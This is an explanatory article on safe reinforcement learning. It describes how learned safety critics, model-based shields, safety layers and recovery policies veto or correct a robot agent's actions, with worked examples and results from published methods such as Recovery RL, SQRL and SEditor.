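# Safety critics, safety layers and recovery policies trained alongside reinforcement-learning agents

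## Agents with a second learned component that can refuse their actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Errors do little harm in a video game, but on a robot one bad movement can break the arm or the object it is holding. Some researchers therefore build agents from two parts. One part, the task policy, proposes actions to earn the reward. The other, generally called a safety filter, can block, change or replace an action before it reaches the motors. Engineers can write a filter by hand or compute it from a model of the environment, but many filters now learn from experience, often the same experience the task policy learns from.

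### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes a robot that must learn to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can continue learning.

At each step this robot is in some state, such as the positions of its gripper and the carton, or a camera image. It takes an action, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The environment then moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward, say 1 when the carton is out of the fridge and 0 at every other step. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these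 probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, the sum

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

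The value function $V(s)$ is the return the robot can expect from state $s$ if it follows a given policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Many algorithms train an actor network, which is the policy, alongside a critic network, which estimates $Q$. Training moves the actor towards actions to which the critic gives high values, so the critic's errors carry over to the actor.

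On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. Off-policy algorithms can also use data from earlier policies or other sources, and they store past transitions (state, action, next state, reward) in a replay buffer. Reusing old data saves a great deal of robot time but can distort estimates of danger. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to be Safe* that a safe action can look dangerous if the buffer still holds runs from an early, unsafe policy, because unsafe actions follow it in those runs. They use a separate, smaller buffer of recent runs for learning about safety.

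### A limit on the average and a veto on single actions

The usual way to add safety to this picture is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, each step now has a cost $c_t$, and the task becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \chi .$$

Suppose the cost is 1 when the carton falls and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends at the first fall. The total cost of an attempt is then either 0 or 1, and its expected value equals the probability of a fall. A limit of $\chi = 0.05$ allows, on average, one fall in twenty attempts.

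This limit applies to an average, so a policy that is careful nineteen times and shoves the carton over on the twentieth satisfies it. The limit also may not hold while the robot is still learning. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) criticize some earlier methods for producing a safe policy only once training has converged.

The filter estimates the risk of each proposed action in the current state and intervenes if the estimate exceeds a fixed risk threshold. This can stop a dangerous action if the estimate is right, but limiting the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the risk of the whole attempt. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of failure at each of four steps, and the total chance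 of failure must stay at or below 10%. A check that allows the risky action whenever the agent could choose only harmless actions afterwards will allow it at every step. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%.

The two kinds of rule can work together. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the policy towards an average limit $\chi$ and also check each action against a threshold $\varepsilon$ while the robot collects data. They derive the threshold from whatever room is left under the limit:

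$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C),$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode (one attempt from start to finish) in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.05 and 0.03 failures per episode last time, the threshold comes to 0.0002. A bad round makes the next one stricter.

### Shields computed from a model

Per-action vetoes predate the learned filters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought them into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems. The engineer must supply the shield with a specification of safe behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified finite model of everything the environment might do in response to an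 action, which the engineer provides too.

Before learning begins, an algorithm combines the two inputs into a game between the agent and a hostile environment, and works backwards from failure. It marks every state from which the environment can force a failure, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, and repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent out of the marked states.

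In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore has to plan ahead. It refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no chance to stop it. The computer built the shield from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

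A shield can act before the agent's choice, by giving the agent a list of permitted actions, or after it, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the agent learns in a filtered environment whose dynamics include the shield's interventions. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield as long as its corrections stay fixed over time, because the shield and environment together then form another Markov decision process. A filter that is still learning does not meet this condition.

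The guarantee also does not cover any safety risk that the model leaves out. Somebody has to write the model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. Nine years later, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library that connects shields to the usual training code and generates models automatically for a family of grid worlds. They still describe modelling other environments as a formidable challenge, and their tool remains restricted to small state spaces.

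### Why researchers turned to learned filters

The model for the robot at the fridge would have to cover how the carton slides on the shelf, how it tips when the gripper touches it off-centre, and how all this looks through a camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to specify the dynamics and constraints exactly when the inputs are images or similar data. In one of the original shielding experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that played the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone. The shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state, but a robot in a kitchen has no such state to read.

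It is easy to recognise that a robot has fallen or dropped an object, but hard to write down in advance which states and actions lead to such failures. Srinivasan and colleagues' method therefore needs only a yes-or-no signal of failure, and learns from the robot's record of failures what leads to them.

Three kinds of learned component can refuse an agent's actions. A safety critic estimates how likely, or how severe, a future failure is if the agent takes a given action in a given state. A safety layer changes a proposed action into a nearby one that it rates as safe. The layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) makes the smallest change that a model learned from data predicts will satisfy the constraints. A recovery policy is a second policy that takes control when the task policy's action looks too risky.

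A learned risk estimate can also measure something different from a shield's. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. This probability doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves, so it stays the same as the agent learns. The safety critics of Srinivasan and colleagues and of Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate the probability of failure if the agent takes the action and then continues with its own filtered behaviour, so the correct estimate changes as that behaviour changes.

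### One control step

*Recovery RL* uses a safety critic together with a recovery policy. To illustrate its control loop, suppose the gripper holds the carton, a jar stands nearby, and the risk threshold is 0.3.

1. The task policy proposes an action: pull the carton straight towards the door.
2. The safety critic takes the current state and the proposed action and returns an estimated risk, say 0.4.
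3. Since 0.4 is above the threshold, the filter discards the proposal and asks the recovery policy for an action, perhaps a small movement away from the jar. Had the estimate been 0.2, the proposal would have gone through unchanged.
4. The robot executes the chosen action and observes the next state, the reward and whether a failure has occurred.
5. The program stores the step twice. The record for the safety critic and the recovery policy holds the action that the robot executed. The record for the task policy holds the action that the task policy proposed, paired with the outcome that followed, so that the task policy learns what its proposals lead to in the filtered environment.
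6. All three networks take a training step on samples from these stores, and the loop begins again.

Other designs differ mainly at the third step. A safety layer would compute a corrected pull instead of handing over control. A safety critic can also work without a recovery policy. Srinivasan and colleagues draw several candidate actions from the task policy, drop those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and choose among the rest, with a preference for actions the policy favours. If none remains, the robot takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk, which in their experiments was typically an action that steadied the robot but earned little reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues redraw up to 100 times before falling back on the lowest-risk action in the same way. With both methods, the robot therefore sometimes executes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold.

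The critic's record at the fifth step contains the small movement away from the jar and its outcome, but not what would have happened with the straight pull.

### Three training arrangements

Designers have to decide when the filter learns, and published methods fall into three arrangements.

Some agents use a filter that is trained first and then frozen. Srinivasan and colleagues begin in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulated four-legged robot walking at 0.3 metres per second, and then move to the real task, the same robot walking at 0.4 metres per second. In this later phase, their algorithm updates the policy but not the safety critic. Their proof that every policy along the way stays safe assumes that the critic is accurate and that the early data cover the states and actions of the later task. A frozen filter keeps any faults it had when it was frozen. *Learning to explore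 when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports that an agent made no mistakes in three training runs with one pretrained safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst. As one remedy, the paper proposes continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

That remedy is the second arrangement, in which the filter trains first and then keeps learning. In *Recovery RL*, the critic and the recovery policy learn before the task begins from a set of transitions that includes deliberate failures. For navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper has to pull one block out from among others, they collected 20,000 transitions by guiding the gripper towards the block and adding random noise at close range so that something was likely to topple. Once the task begins, both components keep updating along with the task policy.

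In the third arrangement, the critic and the policy learn together from scratch. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues starts with both untrained and alternates between updating each. It can use earlier data but does not need any. Some failures occur early in training, because a critic that learns only from a failure signal needs examples of failures before it can predict them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues explicitly accept this and aim for a low failure rate rather than zero failures.

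Joint training updates the task policy and the filter during the same run, on data they produce together. The from-scratch arrangement uses joint training throughout, and *Recovery RL* uses it in its later phase. In the frozen case, Srinivasan and colleagues also train the policy and critic together before freezing the critic. Joint training can lead to co-adaptation, in which the policy and the filter change in response to each other, because the policy determines which actions the filter checks and the filter determines which of these the robot tries.

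A filter can pass an unsafe action (a missed danger) or block a safe one (a false alarm). More training data should reduce both errors if it is collected independently of the agent, but the effect is much less clear when the agent shapes the data.

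## How a safety critic learns to predict failure

To keep the carton from falling, a filter has to block an action several steps before the fall, while the carton is still upright. The safety critic makes this possible by learning to predict failures from the robot's record of when earlier ones happened.

### The risk equation

Let $c = 1$ in a failure state and $c = 0$ in every other state. A robot that fails now or later has either failed already, or has not failed yet and will fail later. Only one of these can be true, so the probability of failing now or later is the sum of their probabilities. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of argument to derive the probability that a robot reaches a target before it enters an unsafe region.

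The robot knows whether it has failed in its present state, so the first probability is simply $c$. The second is zero if the robot has already failed, and otherwise equals the expected risk at the next step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ on that later risk, the result is

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent takes there. In a failure state the second term vanishes and the risk is 1, whatever the action. In any other state, the risk of an action is $\gamma$ times the average risk of what follows.

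Suppose an agent in state B can rush or creep. Rushing ends in a failure state half the time and in a safe finish otherwise, while creeping always ends in the safe finish. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risk of rushing is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.45$, and the risk of creeping is 0.

Expanding the equation over many steps gives the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k c_k$, where $c_k$ is the label $k$ steps from now. Without the factor $(1-c)$, a carton that lay on its side for ten steps would count as ten failures, and the sum could exceed 1. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, describe the factor as making violations absorbing, which means that nothing after a failure changes the risk. Training programs get the same effect by ending the episode at the first failure. At most one label in the sum is then 1, and a failure $k$ steps ahead contributes $\gamma^k$. The critic would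 estimate the probability of ever failing if $\gamma$ were 1, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note, but with a smaller $\gamma$ it estimates a discounted risk, which is lower the further away the failure is.

### Learning from yes-or-no labels

The label $c$ is the only safety information the critic needs. In the simulated block-pulling task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a program sets it to 1 when any block tilts by at least 15 degrees. On a real robot, Shithil and Liu take the label from force limits, forbidden regions or human annotations. Positive labels are scarce. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected 20,000 transitions for the block task before training, and only 363 contained a failure.

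An ordinary classifier could learn from these labels to recognise a toppled block, but it would give no warning before the block toppled. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on its own estimate for the next step. For each stored transition, the program computes a target from the right-hand side of the risk equation and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference:

$$\Big(\hat Q(s,a) - \big[\,c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\,\big]\Big)^2 .$$

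Squared error suits random outcomes because the prediction that minimises it is the average outcome. Once the critic has learned the values of the two end states, a rush from B gives a target of 0.9 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. The average is 0.45, which is also the value from the risk equation.

At the start of training, the network's estimates are arbitrary, but the target for failure states is fixed at 1. The critic therefore first learns to give high values to actions that lead straight into failure, then to actions one step earlier, and so on back along the recorded paths.

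$\bar Q$ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. If the same network supplied both the prediction and the target, every adjustment would also move the target, and errors could compound. In most experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues move the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update. They also train two critics and use the higher estimate of risk, so they take the more cautious estimate when the two disagree.

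### How far ahead the warning comes

If failure is certain in $k$ steps, the risk is $\gamma^k$. The filter intervenes when this exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, which happens when

$$k < \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}.$$

The default settings of Srinivasan and colleagues, a discount of $\gamma = 0.7$ and a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, give a warning six steps ahead. Thananjeyan and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.3 in one navigation task, which gives five steps, and 0.5 and 0.15 in a maze, which gives two. These discounts are far below the 0.99 commonly used for rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.3, the filter would react to a failure that is certain but 119 steps away. *Bresa* (2025), which describes a robot controller with a safety critic, justifies a separate discount for the critic by arguing that risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does.

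The filter gives less warning of an uncertain failure than of a certain one. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a certain failure five steps away has a risk of 0.33, and a failure with a 50% chance two steps away has a risk of 0.32. The filter treats the two almost identically, so a threshold of 0.3 does not limit the chance of failure to 30%.

Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic's risk estimates for the navigation tasks at several values of the discount $\gamma$. With a low $\gamma$, the estimated risk rose steeply right next to an obstacle. With a higher $\gamma$, it rose gradually from further away, which allows earlier detection. With the highest $\gamma$, high risk covered so much of the map that it was hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

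Discounting also has a mathematical justification. A robot that runs a small risk at every step, forever, will eventually fail with probability 1. Fontanari and colleagues point out that an undiscounted critic can then return the same value over much of the state space, which is of little use to a filter. If the chance of failure is 0.1% per step, the undiscounted risk is 1, but the discounted risk with $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.009.

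A discount also rules out false solutions to the risk equation. If a robot stands still forever in a safe state, the equation reduces to $Q = \gamma Q$. Only $Q = 0$ satisfies this when $\gamma$ is below 1, but every number does when $\gamma = 1$, so a mistaken early estimate of 0.8 might never be corrected. Fontanari and colleagues keep $\gamma = 1` by adding target states as successful end points and assuming that the robot always eventually reaches either success or failure.

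### Whose future the critic predicts

The risk equation contains the agent's next action, $a'$, and the designer has to decide which policy supplies it. We can add a state A to the example, from which the action "advance" always leads to B. If the agent then rushes, the risk of advancing is $0.9 \times 0.45 = 0.405$. If it creeps, the risk is 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the advance in the first case and allows it in the second, although the action and its immediate result are the same.

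Suppose the task policy has learned to rush because rushing earns more reward, and the filter makes the agent creep whenever it refuses a rush. The critic could predict any of four futures:

| Whose future | What happens at B | Risk of advancing from A | Verdict at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploratory policy that rushes 80% of the time | Usually a rush | 0.324 | Refuse |
| The task policy without the filter | A rush | 0.405 | Refuse |
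| The task policy and the filter together | The filter refuses the rush (0.45), so the agent creeps | 0 | Allow |
| The safest possible policy | The agent creeps | 0 | Allow |

A critic that learns from everything the agent did while exploring predicts what will happen under an exploratory policy. In the example, the verdict changes when the share of rushes falls below 74%.

A safety critic should predict what would happen under the task policy alone if the agent will run without a filter. With a filter in place, that critic would be predicting unsafe actions that the filter will stop.

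Thananjeyan and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues both define their critics to predict failure under the task policy and the filter together, which is how the system runs. But the filter's decisions depend on the critic, so the critic is predicting outcomes that it helps determine. Fontanari and colleagues call this self-referential. In the example, one can work out B first and then A, but during training the critic estimates both at once, and each estimate affects the other.

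Srinivasan and colleagues ran into this problem. Early in training, their critic rated most actions as likely to fail, and the filter rejected many safe ones. They therefore collected the critic's data with the filter on but computed its targets with actions from the unfiltered policy. They explain this departure from their theory in an appendix. In the A-and-B example, such targets would bring back the 0.405 and the refusal to advance. The workaround may well help while the critic is still inaccurate, but it changes the quantity the critic learns.

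When a safety critic is trained to predict failure under the safest possible policy, its prediction does not depend on the task policy. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the states from which a given policy stays safe and those from which some policy could. The first set always lies inside the second, and may be much smaller if the given policy is unskilled.

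In the table, the last two futures give the same risk, but their risks differ if the filter's replacement action is imperfect. Suppose the filter replaces a rush at B with a retreat that fails one time in ten. The risk of advancing is then 0.081 for the policy and filter together, and still 0 for the safest policy. If the critic underestimates the risk of rushing and the filter allows the rush, the real risk of advancing returns to 0.405. A prediction for the safest policy establishes only that a safe way out of B exists, and whether the agent takes it depends on the filter.

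### Dead ends

A car that approaches a wall too fast reaches a point after which braking can no longer prevent a crash. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, call such states dead ends and argue that a filter should keep the agent out of them but leave every other state open. They illustrate overcautious learning with a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and never practises on them again. The beginner could keep practising if an expert were ready to take the wheel.

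Their critic therefore predicts failure under a recovery policy trained only for safety. The lowest achievable risk is never higher than the risk under the task policy, so at the same threshold, a critic for the safest policy allows every action that a critic for the task policy allows, and possibly more.

In an environment without randomness, this critic can in principle separate dead ends from safe states exactly. The safest policy never fails from a safe state, so its risk there is 0. If every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, any action that enters one has a risk of at least $\gamma^H$ by the paper's way of counting. Zhang and colleagues prove that a threshold of $\gamma^H$, which is about 0.35 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, keeps the agent out of dead ends. They use a smaller threshold in practice because real environments have some randomness and real critics make errors.

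They tested the idea on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. In one task with a point-shaped robot, their method earned an average reward of 14.1 with 236 violations during training. *Recovery RL* earned 1.2 with 408 violations, and an agent without a filter earned 12.6 with 12,375. The results were less clear in other tasks. With a four-legged robot, their method and *Recovery RL* earned almost the same reward, and their method had more violations in training (706 against 546) but fewer in the final test.

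This comparison cannot show which policy's future a critic should predict, because the methods also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues froze their filter before the task began, while *Recovery RL* kept updating its filter during the task. Zhang and colleagues also say the *Recovery RL* critic predicts the task policy's future, but Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on the task policy and filter together.

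A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers took task policies already trained without a filter and ran them with each pretrained filter. In the point-robot task, the *Recovery RL* filter intervened at 55% of steps and the new filter at 28%. The reward rose from 5.5 to 10.6, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 11.6% to zero. In a simpler task with fewer hazardous areas, the new filter again intervened much less and the reward rose from 1.9 to 18.8, but violations increased from 0.4% to 3.2%. The two filters still differed in how they were trained offline. Even so, the experiment supports the claim that a critic for the safest policy gives the agent much more freedom, though with more safety violations in some tasks.

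### Measuring harm instead of probability

A second equation for the safest policy comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid. It uses a function $h(s)$ that measures harm and is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For a robot that must stay half a metre away from a person, $h$ could be 0.5 minus the distance in metres. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give the equation as

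$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

The value of an action is the greatest harm that occurs from now on if the agent keeps that harm as low as it can. If the best path after an action passes the person at 0.6 metres, the value is −0.1 and the action is acceptable. If the best path passes at 0.3 metres, the value is 0.2 and the filter should refuse the action. Unlike a yes-or-no label, $h$ also measures how bad a violation is and how close the robot came to one. In the A-and-B example, let $h$ be 1 in the failure state and −1 everywhere else. Advancing from A then has a value of −1, because the agent can creep at B.

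This equation assumes that each action has one definite result. Versions for uncertain systems usually assume the worst result within a given range, which Fontanari and colleagues consider too cautious when disturbances are random rather than adversarial. The minimum over actions is also hard to compute for a robot with many joints, which has too many possible actions to check. *FAITH* trains a second network, the backup actor, to find actions with low predicted harm.

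The exact equation is also hard to learn from. With the ordinary discounted equations, each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so learning settles on the same answer from any starting point. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. The reachability equation lacks this property. For a robot that stands still in a state with $h = -1$, it reads $Q = \max\{-1, Q\}$, and any value from −1 upwards satisfies it, including values that mean danger. Rao and colleagues trace the usual remedy to work by Jaime Fisac and colleagues in 2019, who introduced a discount:

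$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Now −1 is the only solution in the standing-still case. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot safety, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the exact value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

But for any smaller $\gamma$, the present harm lowers the value, and an unsafe action can look safe. Suppose the robot is in a state with $h = -1$ and will enter a state with $h = 0.1$ at the next step whatever it does. The exact value is 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value is $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.01$, so a filter that allows every value up to zero would allow the action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is positive up to nine steps before this violation and negative at ten.

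*FAITH* treats a value at or below zero as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, and its filter can require an extra safety margin. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions of reachability change its original meaning, and proposes an update meant to preserve it. Neither approach removes the error from approximating the value with a neural network.

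### SQRL, an early safety critic

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), which combines a learned risk estimate with two ways of using it.

During pretraining, the agent practises an easier task with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that encourages varied actions as well as high reward. The program also favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, since their outcomes are the best test of whether the critic correctly separates safe actions from unsafe ones. In the experiment with the four-legged robot, pretraining lasted 500,000 steps.

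In the new task, rejecting risky actions would still leave the policy free to keep proposing them, so SQRL also changes what the policy learns to maximise. Leaving out the term for varied actions, the objective at each step is

$$r(s,a) + \nu\,\big(\varepsilon - \hat Q(s,a')\big),$$

where $a'$ is an action from the unfiltered policy. The weight $\nu$ rises while the estimated risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ and falls while it is lower. This moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safe, including any that it rates wrongly. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, use a safety critic only for learning and not for vetoes. They multiply each reward by the estimated probability that the agent's whole path stays safe, so that a reward of 10 counts as 5 if that probability is one half.

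Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulations. An agent that had to pass two lava pits fell in about 1% of the time while it learned the new task. A four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often without the safety critic. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but plain soft actor-critic was better at turning it. In the lava task, the agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between the pits when it was 0.2.

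The accompanying safety proof is weaker than it may sound. It limits only the discounted risk, and with the default $\gamma = 0.7$ a guaranteed failure ten steps ahead counts as a risk of less than 3%. It also assumes that each action's chance of leading straight to failure is either zero or larger than $\varepsilon$, which excludes small but real chances.

Researchers now use SQRL mainly as a starting point and a baseline. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared *Recovery RL* with it in 2020, and *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) cites this line of work as its inspiration. In October 2026, Shithil and Liu used an SQRL-style critic as a baseline for a robot arm that learned to plug in a USB connector. They gave it the same recovery policy as their own method, SEVI, to compare the critics themselves.

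The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe runs that a critic flags and the share of safe runs that it lets pass. Guessing gives 0.5. The SQRL-style critic scored 0.70 in familiar conditions and 0.58 when they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. SEVI scored 0.84 and 0.74 in the same two conditions. In a simulated task in which the robot had to carry a nut to a peg, the SQRL-style critic scored 0.52 and 0.49, about the same as guessing.

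Over three hours of training on the real arm, unsafe events averaged 56 without a filter, 35 with the SQRL-style critic and 15 with SEVI. SEVI's critic also estimates how much relevant data it has, and the filter intervenes when there is too little, even if the predicted risk is low. When Shithil and Liu switched this check off, unsafe events rose to 32, almost as many as with the SQRL-style critic.

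## How a safety layer changes a proposed action

A safety critic can reject an action, but the robot still needs another action to take. A safety layer computes a replacement by changing the proposed action as little as it can, rather than drawing more candidates from the task policy. If a robot arm is about to brush against a shelf, the layer might shift its path by a centimetre and leave the rest of the movement unchanged.

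### The nearest safe action

The layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, by Gal Dalal and colleagues, works with quantities that a sensor can measure at every step, such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall. Each of these safety signals has a limit. If $z(s)$ is the signal's present value, the layer predicts its next value as

$$z(s') \approx z(s) + g(s)^\top a .$$

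Each number in the vector $g(s)$ measures how strongly one component of the action changes the signal. A neural network computes $g$ from the state, so these numbers can vary between states, but in any one state the prediction is linear in the action. The network learns from recorded transitions by reducing the squared difference between the predicted and measured signal.

Given a proposal $\hat a$ and a limit $C$, the layer looks for the closest action that it predicts will respect the limit:

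$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C .$$

When only one limit is in play, a short formula gives the answer:

$$a^* = \hat a-\beta\, g(s), \qquad \beta=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{z(s)+g(s)^\top\hat a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\}.$$

The numerator is how far the proposed action would push the signal past the limit. If the signal would stay within the limit, $\beta$ is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves the action in the direction that lowers the signal fastest, just far enough to bring the predicted signal down to the limit.

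Suppose the signal is now 0, the limit is 2, the sensitivity is $g=(2,1)$ and the task policy proposes $(1,1)$. The predicted signal is $2+1=3$, which is 1 too high. Dividing this excess by $g^\top g=5$ gives $\beta=0.2$. The corrected action is $(1,1)-0.2\times(2,1)=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has a predicted signal of 2.

The real signal may differ from the predicted one. If the true sensitivity is $(3,1)$, the corrected action produces a signal of $3\times0.6+0.8=2.6$ and breaks the limit. With the right sensitivity, the layer would have chosen $(0.4,\,0.8)$. A safety margin can compensate for some of this error. If the layer uses a limit of 1.5 instead of 2, it chooses $(0.4,\,0.7)$, and the true signal is 1.9. Dalal and colleagues set their limits slightly inside the real boundaries, but their reason is that a moving object needs room to change course.

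The formula also fails when two limits matter at once, because it calculates a correction for each limit but applies only the larger one. Near a corner, for example, each component of the action might have to stay at or below 0.5. For the proposal $(1,1)$, the two corrections are equal, so the formula applies either one and returns $(0.5,\,1)$ or $(1,\,0.5)$, both of which still break a limit. A general optimisation program would find $(0.5,\,0.5)$ but takes more computation. Dalal and colleagues argue that a robot among obstacles usually has only one nearest obstacle, and they report no trouble near corners in their own tasks.

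The tests used four simulations. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. In each task, the layer first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions and then stayed fixed. Agents with the layer never violated a limit in any of the ten training runs per task. Agents that instead lost reward for going near the boundaries still ended a significant share of their episodes in a violation. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

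In one experiment, a model trained on episodes that each repeated a single random action predicted the recorded signals more accurately than one trained on episodes with a new random action at every step, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. This is probably because the layer has to be right about actions it might switch to, and the repetitive data contained less variety. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a layer is safe.

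The same design did much worse in *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compared methods for simulated driving. There the linear model learned alongside the policy, after a warm-up period in which it made no corrections. In a task with a speed limit, the car still exceeded the limit on an average of 76 steps per episode, out of at most 500. In a traffic simulation, the safety layer's car had about 13 unsafe steps per episode, while a method that only penalised predicted risk during training had about 4 and reached the destination equally often.

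The researchers attribute the poor results to the linear model, which makes errors and looks only one step ahead. A car can satisfy a distance limit at the next step but already be going too fast to satisfy it at the step after. The driving tasks also used a yes-or-no cost, which a linear model probably fits less well than a distance. The experiments differ from the original ones in too many ways to attribute the poor results to joint training alone.

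### SEditor: a second policy that edits the first

A layer can use a safety critic to account for risks further in the future. But the critic's predicted risk is generally not linear in the action, so the short formula no longer applies. The robot could search for the nearest acceptable action at every step, but this search becomes slow for a robot with many joints. The alternative is to train a network to produce the correction directly.

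*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) describes a version called SEditor. The task policy proposes an action $\hat a$. A second policy, the editor, takes the state and $\hat a$ as input and outputs a change $\Delta a$. The robot then executes $\hat a+2\Delta a$, clipped to the permitted range. If each component of $\hat a$ and $\Delta a$ runs from −1 to 1, the factor of 2 lets the editor turn a −1 into a 1, so it can completely overrule the task policy.

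Both policies start untrained and learn together, with two critics that rate the edited action $a$. One critic, $Q$, estimates future reward. The other, $Q_c$, estimates future violations as a negative number, so higher is safer. The task policy learns to maximise $Q(s,a)$, and the editor learns to maximise

$$-\max\{0,\ Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\}+\lambda\, Q_c(s,a).$$

The first term is the amount by which the edit is expected to reduce the reward, or zero if no reduction is expected. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the agent violates its constraints more often than a target rate, and falls when it violates them less often. The target limits the average violation rate. SEditor has no risk threshold for single actions, and an edited action can still be unsafe.

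Yu and colleagues measure the size of an edit by how much reward it loses, because two actions can be far apart and equally good for the task. In one of their racing simulations, there is an obstacle ahead, and the editor changes the task policy's action from steering left to steering right. The two actions are far apart, but the predicted reward is no lower. At another moment, the car is close to the edge of the track, and a slight change in steering might make it miss the next reward.

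Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the nearest safe action is not always best. In a pendulum task and a drone task, they compared ways of correcting actions using filters computed from a model. Averaged over five learning algorithms, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one that need not be similar worked better than moving it to the closest safe action.

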